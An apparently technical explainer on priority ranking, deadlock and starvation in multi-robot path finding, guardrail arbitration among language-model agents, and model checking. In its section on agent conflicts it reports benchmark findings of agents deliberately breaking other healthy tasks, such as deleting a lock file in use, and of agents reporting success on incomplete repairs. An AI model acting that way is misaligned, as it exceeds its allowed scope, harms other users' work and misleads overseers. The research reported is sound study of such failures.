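When a low-ranked agent has no alternative route, its enforcer looks for any single safe step. If there is none, it finds the shortest path to a free cell through cells that other agents occupy, and every agent on that path moves one step along it. Only the highest-ranked agent is exempt. This last resort affects other agents' paths, so it works only if their enforcers cooperate.

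The ranking depends on pairs of flags. Robot A keeps a flag for robot B, B keeps one for A, and both start at 0. When A reaches its goal after communicating with B, it sets its flag for B to 1. If B's flag for A is still 0, A then ranks below B. When B reaches its goal too, both flags return to 0. While the flags are equal, a fixed starting order determines which robot ranks higher.

When A reaches a goal, it therefore drops in priority below every robot it has met that has not yet caught up. Similarly, dining philosophers drop below all their neighbours after eating.

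### How long can an agent be delayed?

Raju and colleagues prove that, with *n* agents and a lookahead of *ℓ*, an agent deviates from its intended path for at most *n*²*ℓ* steps before it reaches its goal. The highest-ranked agent can follow its own path, but earlier manoeuvres may have left it up to *nℓ* steps from its goal. The lowest-ranked agent may have to wait for the *n* − 1 others to reach their goals, at up to *nℓ* steps each. It then needs up to *nℓ* steps itself, for a total of (*n* − 1)*nℓ* + *nℓ* = *n*²*ℓ*.

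The paper's introduction describes the maximum deviation as linear in the number of agents, but the lemma, the main theorem and the conclusion use the quadratic figure. The linear figure, *nℓ*, applies only to an agent that already has the highest rank.

| Agents, with a lookahead of 3 | Bound for any agent, *n*²*ℓ* | Bound once an agent ranks highest, *nℓ* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 steps | 9 steps |
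| 5 | 75 steps | 15 steps |
| 50 | 7,500 steps | 150 steps |

If a warehouse robot crosses one 2-metre cell per second, a 75-step wait lasts 75 seconds and a 7,500-step wait lasts just over two hours. The shorter wait may be acceptable in a warehouse, but the 7,500-step limit is useful only as proof that the wait ends.

The bound also covers only one short stretch of a journey. Raju and colleagues divide longer paths into blocks of *ℓ* steps and treat the end of each block as a goal. A 30-step journey with a lookahead of 3 has ten blocks, so the bound for the whole journey is 750 steps with 5 agents and 75,000 with 50. Actual delays would approach these figures only if nearly every agent kept getting in the way of nearly every other.

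The experiments measured planning time rather than delay. With three agents, one enforcer took about 0.09 seconds to find a new path, whether the grid had 9 cells or 2,500. A central shield for three agents on the smallest grid would have required searching about 10⁸ states, compared with 18 for each enforcer.

With 50 agents and a lookahead of 10, one enforcer took 1.67 seconds. Since the agents replan in order of rank, a conflict involving all of them could take 50 × 1.67 = 83.5 seconds to resolve, but at one step per second, a lookahead of 10 gives them 10 seconds' warning. With five agents and a lookahead of 5, the worst case was 1 second, which leaves enough time. The software was written in Python and ran on an ordinary processor, so a faster implementation could handle more agents.

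Raju and colleagues also ran two tests in Gazebo, a robot simulator. In one, eight agents followed random paths among buildings and had to stay at least two cells apart. In the other, nine agents filled a three-by-three square and the middle agent had to get out. When that agent reached the highest rank, the agents in its way moved aside. The paper does not report how long any agent waited in either test, so the bound has not been compared with actual delays.

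### Where the proof applies

The proof requires a map on which an agent can still get from every place to every other if any one link is closed. The aisle breaks this condition if it is the only connection between two zones. In that case, if A outranks C and they meet in the aisle, C's enforcer cannot find a way round. C may still be able to back out, but the proof does not guarantee it.

A second aisle between the zones restores the condition, as long as the rest of the map meets it too. A charging bay at the end of a narrow spur would violate the condition again, because the spur is the only way in and out.

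All agents must also share their next steps and follow the same rules. A person, or a robot from a company that uses another scheme, would not replan or move aside. In the planning-time experiments, the agents exchanged information through shared memory, so lost or late messages were not tested. The cells must also be long enough for an agent to brake within one.

The ranking also has an error, because the flags and the starting order can together produce a cycle, although Raju and colleagues state that they always produce a single order of all the agents. For example, a cycle can arise when the starting order is A, C, B, all three robots are in contact, and they reach their goals in the order A, B, A, C.

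| Event | Higher of A and B | Higher of A and C | Higher of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A | C |
| A reaches its goal | B | C | C |
| B reaches its goal | A | C | C |
| A reaches its next goal | B | C | C |
| C reaches its goal | B | A | C |

When C reaches its goal, it catches up with both A and B, so the starting order again ranks A above C and C above B. But B outranks A, because A has reached one more goal than B since they were last level. None of the three has the highest rank, and the proof of the bound depends on one of them having it.

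A designer can fix this by having each robot broadcast the time it last reached a goal. The robot with the earliest time ranks highest, and identity numbers break ties. This ordering cannot contain a cycle, and a robot still drops to the bottom when it reaches a goal. The robots need a common clock, but small clock errors affect only the order of robots that finished at nearly the same time.

More recent work on decentralized shields concentrates on safety. For example, *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides one shared safety requirement into local obligations for the agents. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works out which actions are safe for each agent from what that agent can observe, without communication. A list of safe actions does not ensure that every agent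 gets a turn, so a designer would still need a rule for sharing turns.

### Pushing other robots out of the way

Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019) rank robots by a number of this kind in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*. Their algorithm, PIBT, plans one step at a time. A robot's priority rises by one at every step until it reaches its goal, then drops to its starting value. Starting values are between 0 and 1 and differ for each robot, so there are no ties. The token counts in *Rules of the Road* are similar, but they reset whenever a car moves forward rather than only when it arrives.

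At each step, the robots choose their next places in order of priority. Suppose A has the highest priority and chooses the place C occupies. C inherits A's priority, as a program does when it blocks a more urgent one, and must choose its next place immediately. If C chooses B's place, B inherits the same priority and chooses next.

Inheritance alone could push a robot into a dead end. If B has nowhere to go, it reports failure to C, which tries its next choice. If C has no other choice, it reports failure to A, which then tries another place. This is the backtracking in the algorithm's name. No robot moves until all of them have a place for the next step, so a failed attempt uses only computing time.

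PIBT guarantees that every robot reaches its goal within *D* × *n* steps if every two neighbouring places on the map lie on a loop. Here *n* is the number of robots and *D* is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between any two places. The loops ensure that the highest-priority robot can always take the next step on its shortest route. Even if a loop is full, the robots on it can all move round together, with the last one taking the place that the first one leaves. The highest-priority robot arrives within *D* steps and then drops to the lowest priority, and the next robot becomes the highest-priority one.

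On an open grid of 50 by 50 cells, *D* is 98, so PIBT's bound for 50 robots is 4,900 steps for a whole journey. The corresponding bound for Raju and colleagues' enforcers is 75,000 steps for a journey of 30 steps. Both bounds are guarantees, not measured delays, but PIBT's is much stronger.

On a map with two-way links, the loop condition is the same as Raju and colleagues', so a map with a lone aisle fails it until a second aisle is added. Okumura and colleagues point out that real robots may have difficulty moving round a full loop together, because they would all have to start at the same moment. If the designer forbids this, the guarantee needs at least one free place and a map that stays connected when any one place is closed. Two aisles that meet at a single crossing would fail this stricter condition, because closing the crossing would disconnect the zones.

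The scheme also guarantees only that each robot reaches its goal at some time, not that all robots are at their goals at once. A robot that has arrived has low priority, so others may push it away again. That is acceptable for deliveries, where a robot gets a new destination on arrival, but not if all the robots have to park for the night. Okumura and colleagues observed a livelock of this kind in their experiments.

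### Robots that turn and brake

PIBT assumes that a robot can leave its place in one step. Many warehouse robots have to turn before they can drive away, so a robot that is supposed to move may still be in the way at the next step.

*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) separates agreeing on a move from making it. If robot A pushes robot C while C is facing the wrong way, C starts to turn and A waits. When robots in a full loop need to move round it, they move only if they are all facing the right way. Otherwise, those facing the wrong way turn and the rest wait.

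Tao and colleagues also add two remedies for maps and situations that PIBT handles badly. If two robots block each other near a dead end and have room to swap places, the higher-priority robot temporarily gives way. After one robot has pushed another a set number of times, the pushed robot tries its possible next places in random order, which may end a livelock but doesn't guarantee a limit on the wait. The complete method solved problems with up to 1,000 robots within seconds, and the researchers also tested it on real TurtleBot4 robots.

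Vehicles that cannot stop instantly need a similar change. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) gives each vehicle a fallback "stop path" that includes its braking distance. If A's planned path crosses C's stop path, C inherits A's priority and plans next. If C cannot find another path, A has to change its plan. This scheme combines the fallback invariant with inheritance, since a vehicle whose plan fails can still follow its stop path.

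Tao and colleagues describe LaCAM, which searches over the positions of all the robots together and uses PIBT to generate each next step. Real-Time LaCAM continues the search while the robots are moving, and it will find a solution if one exists. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) notes that PIBT may choose inefficient routes because it makes each decision locally, a weakness that LaCAM's search addresses. Instead of using such a search, the paper trains a system to choose the order in which robots plan. A designer who used a learned order would need to add an age limit to rule out starvation.

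### When the oldest request is not the most urgent

Rotation shares delays fairly, but it can make a robot with an urgent task wait behind one that has simply waited longer. Suppose A is carrying a leaking battery to a safe area, and C has been waiting for five minutes with empty pallets. If waiting time alone determines the order, C goes first and A waits another 10 seconds. With 50 robots in the queue, A could wait more than eight minutes.

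Ranking by hazard first and age second lets A go ahead, but starvation can return. If urgent requests arrive often enough to fill the aisle, C never gets in, however long it has waited. Okumura and colleagues use this kind of ranking in their warehouse version, where robots with a task outrank robots without one. It works there because a robot leaves the higher class when it completes its task. With a class based on hazard, new urgent requests may keep arriving as earlier ones finish.

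One compromise is to treat an urgent request as though it were already 60 seconds old. When an urgent robot makes a request, it then goes ahead of any ordinary robot that has waited less than 60 seconds, but not one that has waited longer. Once C has waited 60 seconds, at most one robot is in the aisle and one other is ahead of C. C therefore enters after at most 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 seconds, even if A and B make only urgent requests.

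A longer head start protects urgent robots better but lengthens C's longest wait by the same amount. The locking threshold in Au and colleagues' junction could serve a similar purpose. Hazard would determine the order until a car had waited 26.5 seconds, and age would determine it after that.

Neither compromise is suitable if a delay could injure someone, because an old request could still go ahead of an emergency. These emergencies need absolute precedence, and the designer must make sure they cannot take up all the aisle time. If there are at most two emergency trips a minute, they use at most 20 seconds of it, which leaves at least 40 for the other robots to share by age. If emergencies are more frequent than the aisle can handle, changing the ranking will not help, and the warehouse needs another route.

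## Arbitration between software agents built on language models

Developers now give language models tools for editing files, changing databases and sending money. A model with such tools works as a software agent. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call until it finishes its task. Its safety monitor, or guardrail, can block a call, rewrite it or escalate it, for example to a person, as *What Can Be Enforced?* describes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guardrail that checks every call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In tests on five language models, agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade without the guardrail and none with it.

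Agents often share files, databases, accounts and a queue of requests awaiting human approval, so a guardrail that checks only its own agent can miss many problems. *MAS-Guard* (2026) adds a layer that also checks what agents send and delegate to one another, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lets a decision about one agent depend on what another has done. When two guardrails conflict, the designer still has to choose which one takes priority.

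### A rollback stuck behind a review queue

Suppose an online shop runs several agents. A deployment agent plans to reorganize the order database, and its guardrail freezes the database's structure and settings until a person reviews the plan. Then payments start to fail. An incident agent traces the fault to a setting that changed that morning, and its guardrail requires an immediate rollback to the old value, but the freeze blocks it. The review that would lift the freeze is queued behind 12 routine requests, such as corrections to web pages, and the only reviewer on duty takes 5 minutes per request.

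If the reviewer handles requests in order of arrival, the rollback waits 13 × 5 = 65 minutes. If routine requests rank above the review because the reorganization has no deadline, and a new routine request arrives every 5 minutes, the rollback waits indefinitely.

This is the same priority inversion as on robot A's computer, except that the limited resource is a person's time instead of processor time. The deployment agent holds the lock that the incident agent needs, and routine work keeps the deployment agent from releasing it. *AgentRM* (2026) lists both this kind of delay and starvation as scheduling problems in agent systems.

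Priority inheritance fixes this problem. When the freeze blocks the rollback, the review that will lift the freeze takes on the incident's rank. The reviewer starts that review right after finishing the current request, so the rollback waits at most 10 minutes. The freeze has to include a record of which review will lift it. Only the guardrail software should be able to raise a request's rank, since agents could otherwise raise the rank of their own requests.

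Ageing would help less. *Chimera* (2026) promotes any request that its scheduler has passed over too many times, whether the request concerns an incident or a spelling correction. Taking the quickest requests first could be even worse. *Justitia* (2025) found that a steady stream of small agent jobs can delay a large one indefinitely under that rule.

Even 10 minutes is long when payments are failing, and the reviewer may reject the reorganization without mentioning the rollback. It would be better to approve the rollback in advance, together with the change it reverses, and exempt it from any later freeze. The incident agent can then roll back without waiting for the queue, and the guardrail only has to check that nobody has altered the setting since the approval.

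*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a review queue in which related work pauses until a person decides. The paper's proofs cover the system's invariants, log and data types, but not how long a request waits.

### When "deny always wins" is safe

Access-control systems have long had to combine rules that disagree about a request. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is one standard for such rules. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list its four basic combining methods, which would treat the rollback differently.

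| Method | How it decides | What happens to the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | One denial blocks the action | The freeze blocks it, and payments keep failing |
| Permit overrides | One permission is enough | It goes ahead, but so does anything else that any guardrail permits |
| First applicable | The first rule in the list that applies decides | The order of the list settles it |
| Only one applicable | If several policies apply, the system reports an error | Nothing happens until someone resolves the error |

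"First applicable" is a fixed ranking of rules. "Only one applicable" detects conflicts but does not resolve them. The International Telecommunication Union's version of the standard (ITU, 2013) also includes "deny unless permit", which blocks an action if no rule permits it. This covers the case where a guardrail crashes and gives no answer.

Many designers let denials override other decisions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ranks Deny above Approve, which requires someone's approval, and Approve above Allow. A specific rule beats a broad one only if both have the same effect. A narrow rule that allows rollbacks during incidents therefore loses to a broad rule that denies all changes. To permit the rollbacks, the operator would have to write an exception into the broad rule, or make that rule return Approve and handle the resulting approval requests.

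Letting denials win is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is unsafe here because the incident guardrail enforces a rule about the world, such as "payments must not fail for more than ten minutes", and blocking the rollback breaks that rule. For actions like the rollback, the designer has to compare the harm of acting with the harm of waiting.

Denying conflicting actions can also block progress, even where waiting does no harm. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) compared five ways of settling conflicts between six agents at a doorway. When the environment rejected all conflicting moves, the six agents never all got through in any episode. They all got through in 62.5 per cent of episodes when identity numbers or tickets decided who went first, and in 50 per cent when the agents moved one after another or rotated.

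The same paper tested four users competing for one to four places. An older version of the software checked each request separately against the same earlier state, and it overbooked in all 72 cases where there were too few places for everyone. Rejecting conflicting requests prevented overbooking but admitted nobody when places were short. Checking the requests one after another filled every place and never overbooked.

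Some agent systems settle conflicts by voting, by asking a language model, or by picking the policy whose wording is closest to the request. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) points out that the last method makes the outcome partly random, and that no existing approach gives formal guarantees when, for example, a soft rule about content conflicts with a hard rule about access. Conflicts are also harder to foresee when a machine-learned classifier decides which rules apply. In an example from *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026), a question about biostatistics could match the profiles of both a researcher and a medical professional, and so unlock both sets of permissions.

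### Language models as dining philosophers

Agents might instead resolve conflicts among themselves. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this by giving copies of one language model the dining philosophers problem. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and its two forks. An agent that gets both forks eats for one step, and the software then releases them. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

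| Five agents | Episodes per setting | Deadlock rate when all act at once | 95% interval | Deadlock rate when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11.2–46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34.2–74.2% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48.1–85.5% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74.4–96.5% | 0% |

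When they acted simultaneously, all five models deadlocked more often than random choices did, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the random baseline's. This happens because identical agents reason the same way. In an episode with three GPT-5.2 agents, each decided to take its right fork first, two of them explicitly to follow a "consistent order". Each then held one fork and needed another.

The environment's priority rule gave a disputed fork to the agent with the lower number. It did not apply in that episode because no two agents had reached for the same fork.

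Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 74.4–96.5% |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 5% | 0.9–23.6% |
| Ordering rule in the prompt | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
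| Advice in the prompt to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 64.0–94.8% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 3.5–25.6% |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. With one round, an agent reads its neighbours' messages one step late, after those neighbours have acted. Three rounds let the agents answer one another before any of them acts, but this requires four to five times as many calls to the model. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 per cent.

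The ordering rule required even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, so they could not end up waiting on one another in a circle. It added no overhead and produced 22 meals in 30 steps, the most of any remedy with five agents. But the meals were shared unevenly, scoring 0.41 on a fairness scale where 1 means equal meals, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages.

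### What the benchmark counts as a deadlock

DPBench ends an episode as soon as every agent holds exactly one fork. No agent can eat at that moment, but the state need not be permanent, because any agent could put its fork down at the next step. If the random baseline picks each of the four actions with equal probability, the chance that at least one of five agents does so is 76 per cent (1 − 0.75⁵). Most of the baseline's "deadlocks" would therefore have begun to clear immediately. The language models might have recovered less often, but the benchmark doesn't test this because it ends the episode first.

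It also counts episodes that run out of time without progress. Claude Opus 4.5's high rate when its agents take turns comes from these timeouts. The agents spent about 36 per cent of their actions waiting. In the episodes that timed out, no agent held two forks or put one down, though a longer time limit might have changed the result.

The measure may also explain part of the fall from 90 to 10 per cent with ten agents. A ring of philosophers can deadlock only if all of them hold the fork on the same side, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. Random choices also led to deadlock less often with ten agents than with five (in none of 30 episodes rather than 4), although chance alone could produce that difference.

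The lower chance of ten agents all grabbing the same side probably does not explain the whole fall in the deadlock rate. If each agent independently prefers the same side and the first grab settles the episode, a rate of 90 per cent with five agents means that each picks that side 98 per cent of the time. The rate with ten agents would then still be 81 per cent. A weaker preference with many chances to deadlock would fit better. If each agent picked that side 60 per cent of the time and the group had 25 chances, the rate would be 90 per cent with five agents and 14 per cent with ten. But then the five agents should have eaten fairly often before deadlocking, and Gemini's ate less than half as many meals per step as the random ones. An experiment that let the episodes continue could show whether the ten agents coordinate better or are just less likely to all grab the same side.

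All five models date from 2025. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, with five agents and 30 episodes per model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 per cent of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent. These agents took turns in a shuffled order and had slightly different actions, so the rates are not comparable with those in DPBench and do not show how the newer models would do when acting simultaneously.

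A smaller model in the same study, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in only 17 per cent of episodes and never ate a meal. It still scored 0.83, close to Grok's 0.85, because the score gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock. Anyone who tests an arbitration scheme this way should count meals as well as deadlocks.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The ordering rule worked in DPBench even though it was only a paragraph in the prompt, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that a prompt is a reasonable way to give agents a protocol. The rule still prevents deadlock if one agent disobeys it, although Hasan and BusiReddyGari write that every agent has to follow it. Three of the five agents take the right fork first and two take the left, so a deadlock requires at least two agents to disobey.

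The environment's code also prevented agents from taking a fork that another agent held. This enforced the safety property, so the prompt only had to ensure progress.

Promises between agents are less reliable. In DPBench's tests with messages, agents did what they had announced about 76 per cent of the time, though an earlier version of the paper reports 29 to 44 per cent. If five agents each keep their promises 76 per cent of the time, independently, all five do so only 25 per cent of the time. In the dining philosophers problem, a broken promise may even help by breaking the symmetry between agents. But if two agents have agreed not to write to the same account at once, a single broken promise can corrupt the account.

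*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when no code protects a resource another task is using. Each agent had a task that needed something a healthy task was already using, such as a network port, a lock file or a meeting room, and had enough privileges to stop that other task. Across 268 cases and 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, agents completed their own task and broke the other one in 44.5 per cent of runs. Asking agents in the prompt not to affect existing work lowered this only to 38.2 per cent.

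The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5 per cent of those. One agent found a lock file that another process was using, deleted it and continued. The cases are stress tests in isolated containers, and most combinations ran only once, so the figures do not estimate how often such interference happens in ordinary use.

In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) moved the protection into code. Their software records who owns each resource, when the ownership expires and how to check that the owner's task is healthy. When another agent's action would harm a healthy task, the software limits the action, offers an alternative or makes the agent wait. The harmful action can proceed only with a one-time override specific to the agent, operation and resource. They compared the software with other safeguards on 60 conflicts, using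 two small models.

| Safeguard | Runs that broke the existing task | Runs that finished the new task and kept the existing one healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| Request in the prompt | 73.3% | 21.7% |
| Lock that does not record an owner | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% |

The plain lock made no difference because it only made the agents take turns, which did not make destructive actions any less destructive. The list of forbidden operations protected every existing task but also blocked most of the new ones, which is the drawback of always giving denials priority.

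LeaseGuard works only if agents cannot reach the resource another way, such as through an unrestricted command line. An early version also accepted a forged task name as proof of ownership. If a healthy task fails to renew its ownership in time, another agent may destroy it, just as a robot stalled in the aisle is in danger if its reservation expires. A one-time override would suit the rollback that the online shop's reviewer approved in advance.

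Enforcement does not have to make agents less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks in code can raise task success by blocking calls that would silently corrupt data. When LEANGUARD's refusals included the rule that had been broken, agents repeated fewer blocked calls than after a bare refusal, and four of the five models completed more tasks. Designers should therefore put the priority ranking in code and explain it in the prompt.

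Code enforces even a bad rule exactly as written. *NOMOS* (2026) therefore looks for defects in a written policy before turning it into checks on tool calls. *VEPA* (2026) revises a policy already in use as failures appear, and tries to avoid updates that contradict existing rules.

The designer also has to decide whether the agent or the guardrail calls for arbitration. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* recommends a central arbiter that activates only when an agent requests it, and that passes conflicts it cannot resolve to a person. But Xie and colleagues' agents stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4 per cent of the runs where they reported a conflict, so it is safer for the guardrail to call the arbiter. Microsoft's *Detect and resolve conflicts using GitHub-native arbitration* takes this approach for shared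 code, with compulsory automatic checks and escalation to a person after two failures. Each escalation adds to someone's review queue, so the queue also needs to be ranked.

### Locks when an agent thinks for minutes

Even enforced locks can work badly, because language models are slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a tool call may take milliseconds while the reasoning before it takes seconds or minutes. Meanwhile, other agents can change the shared data several times. An agent may hold its locks for an entire task, whereas a database transaction holds them only for an instant.

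*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of agents working at the same time on a live computer cluster. In one case, a repair agent listed the services running a faulty version of their software. Before it replaced that version, another agent made a trial copy of one of the services. The copy contained the faulty software but wasn't on the list, so the repair missed it. Both agents reported success.

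With ordinary locks, each agent locked what it had read and then needed to change something the other had locked. Across ten similar workloads, locks led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and saved almost no time compared with running the agents one after another. Restarting an agent after each conflict was slower than that and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of trials ended correctly.

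Lyu and colleagues instead notify an agent when something it has read changes, and let it repair the affected part of its work. Notices alone can cause a livelock. If one agent keeps *x* at half of *y* while the other keeps *y* at half of *x*, each change triggers another indefinitely. CoAgent therefore ranks the agents at launch and sends notices only from earlier agents to later ones. The earlier agent sets its number once, the later one adjusts its own to match the rule, and both stop. In the cluster, the second agent received a notice about the repair and changed only the software version in its copy. The two tasks took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other.

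This design sensibly has code set the order and undo changes that arrive out of turn, while the language model judges what a change means for its task. The model's judgement is the weak point. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered, and the proof of correctness assumes that this never happens.

An irreversible action, such as a payment, has to wait until every earlier agent has finished. If the shop's incident agent starts last and needs to refund customers, it could have to wait for the deployment agent's entire task, including the review. To prevent this delay, the designer would have to reserve an early rank for emergencies before any agent starts.

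## Verifying a scheme before it is used

Careful reasoning can miss mistakes in a priority scheme. The 1990 rule for priority inheritance let priority inversion return, and the flags that Raju and colleagues use to rank their enforcers can form a cycle. Both faults appear only when events happen in a particular order, which may never occur in a test. Software tools can search every order of events in a model of the scheme, or check a proof that covers every order.

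### The procedure

1. Model the agents, monitors and messages. List the conditions each agent can be in, the steps it can take, the rule by which its monitor permits each step, and the messages that may be on their way.
2. Write the safety property as an invariant, such as "at most one robot is in the aisle".
3. Write the progress property as "every request is eventually granted".
4. State the fairness assumptions, such as "a robot in the aisle eventually leaves", and the delay assumptions, such as "a message arrives within half a second or not at all".
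5. Check the properties. If one fails, repair the scheme or correct the model, then check everything again, since a repair can break a property that held before.

Many engineers write such models in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. In TLA+, "P leads to Q" means that whenever P is true, Q is true at that moment or later, so the progress property for C is "C is waiting" leads to "C is in the aisle". TLA+ has no direct way to express a deadline in seconds or a statistic such as the 95th-percentile wait (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*).

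A model checker is a program that starts from the model's initial state, follows every possible step and records each state it reaches. It tests the invariant in every state. To check progress, it searches for a loop, allowed by the fairness assumptions, in which a request stays unanswered. When a property fails, it prints the steps that led to the failure. The search is exhaustive for the model, but it covers only a fixed number of agents, and the number of states grows quickly as agents are added.

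In theorem proving, a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof and a program checks every step. One proof can cover any number of robots at any speed, because it treats these quantities as symbols. However, the person or AI system must first find the proof, and a failed attempt does not show whether the scheme is wrong or the proof only lacks a step.

### A fixed priority in the aisle

Only one robot at a time may use the aisle, and A ranks above B, which ranks above C. Each robot in the model is out (O), waiting (W) or in the aisle (I), so "IWO" means that A is in the aisle, B is waiting and C is out. A robot that is out may start waiting at any time. A waiting robot may enter if the aisle is empty and no higher-ranked robot is waiting. A robot in the aisle may leave at any time. For now, the model assumes that every robot immediately knows the others' states.

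Starting from OOO, the model can reach 20 states.

| Aisle | States |
|---|---|
| Empty | OOO, OOW, OWO, OWW, WOO, WOW, WWO, WWW |
| A inside | IOO, IOW, IWO, IWW |
| B inside | OIO, OIW, WIO, WIW |
| C inside | OOI, OWI, WOI, WWI |

The other seven combinations of letters would put two or three robots in the aisle. None of the model's 43 steps leads to them, so the invariant holds. Every state also has at least one step out of it, so the model cannot deadlock.

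Progress depends on fairness assumptions. Without any, the checker would return a trivial counterexample in which A enters the aisle and stays there. The designer therefore assumes that a robot in the aisle eventually leaves, and that a robot eventually enters if it has lasting permission to do so. The checker can then return this loop:

| Step | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start of the loop | IWW |
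| A leaves | OWW |
| B enters | OIW |
| A requests the aisle again | WIW |
| B leaves | WOW |
| A enters | IOW |
| B requests the aisle again | IWW |

The last state is the same as the first, so the loop can repeat forever with C waiting. The loop obeys both fairness assumptions because A and B always leave and C never has permission to enter. C never has permission because the aisle is empty only in OWW, where B is waiting, and in WOW, where A is waiting.

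A model with only two robots could hide this fault. Its loop is IW, OW, WW, in which B has permission to enter at OW, but A requests the aisle again before B does so. A designer might assume that a robot eventually enters if it gets permission again and again, even if each permission is brief. Under that stronger assumption, the two-robot loop is ruled out and the fixed ranking passes the check. The three-robot loop is still possible because C never gets permission in it.

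If a robot drops to the bottom of the ranking whenever it leaves the aisle, the model has to record the ranking too. There are six possible rankings, so the model has 6 × 20 = 120 states. Suppose the old loop starts again at IWW with the ranking A, B, C. A leaves, and the ranking becomes B, C, A. B enters, A requests the aisle again, and B leaves, which makes the ranking C, A, B. The state is now WOW. A entered from this state before, but now C outranks A, so C enters.

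No such loop remains in the model. While C is waiting, only a robot that outranks C can enter, and it drops below C when it leaves. Nothing moves C down, so at most two turns pass before C's. To check this limit by machine, the designer can add a counter for the turns that other robots finish while C waits, and test the invariant that the counter never exceeds two. Wayne recommends adding such variables for properties that span several steps.

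With ten robots, the model would have about 22 billion states. It is sensible to check three or four robots by machine, which finds most mistakes quickly, and to prove the argument about C's rank for any number of robots.

### Adding the messages

Real robots learn one another's conditions by radio. If each robot acts on the latest messages it has received, the checker now finds a safety violation in four steps: A requests the aisle, B requests it, B enters before A's request arrives, and A enters before B's notice arrives.

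The scheme still fails if the designer requires a robot to get an answer from every other robot before it enters. Under this rule, a robot delays its answer while it is in the aisle, or while it is waiting and outranks the robot that asked. Suppose B asks while A is elsewhere, so A answers. Before C answers B, A asks for the aisle as well. A outranks B, so B answers A. C then answers both, and A and B both drive in.

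Ranking the requests by age removes that counterexample. A made its request after answering B, so A's request is younger and B can delay its answer. But if A's clock is slow, A may stamp its request with an earlier time than B's, and both robots may again drive in. Each robot can prevent this by stamping its request later than any stamp it has received and using identity numbers to break ties. Two robots then cannot both collect all the answers, however late the messages are.

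Progress is still guaranteed only if every answer eventually arrives. If C breaks down and cannot answer, A and B wait forever. The designer has to decide whether to accept that or let an operator remove C from the list of robots whose answers count.

### A priority inversion in RTEMS

RTEMS is an open-source operating system used in satellite instruments, medical devices and particle accelerators. *Verifying Nested Lock Priority Inheritance in RTEMS with Java Pathfinder* (Gadia, Artho and Bloom, 2016) examines how RTEMS handles tasks that hold several locks. RTEMS had the same fault as the 1990 rule, so a task could lose its inherited priority too early. Developers already knew of the fault and could avoid it by keeping the inherited priority until the task had released all its locks, but this lengthened the delays that a timing analysis had to allow for.

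Gadia and colleagues modeled the locking code, about 730 lines of C, in 600 lines of Java. The model checker, Java Pathfinder, runs a program until the outcome depends on which task goes next, then stores the state and tries each possibility in turn. Whenever a task releases a lock, the model tests whether that task still outranks every task waiting for its other locks.

With three tasks that each take two of three locks, and three possible priorities for each task, there are 19,683 combinations. Most differ only in the names of the locks or tasks. Removing these repeats left 31 patterns of locks and 4 of priorities, or 124 combinations.

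The checker reproduced the inversion. In the repaired version, a task that asks for a lock also raises the priorities stored with the locks that the holder took later, so the holder returns to the urgent task's priority when it releases an inner lock. The repaired model passed in all 25 lock patterns that cannot deadlock. The largest had 93.6 million states and took just over two hours to check. In the 6 patterns that can deadlock because tasks take the locks in conflicting orders, the checker found the deadlock, sometimes within a second.

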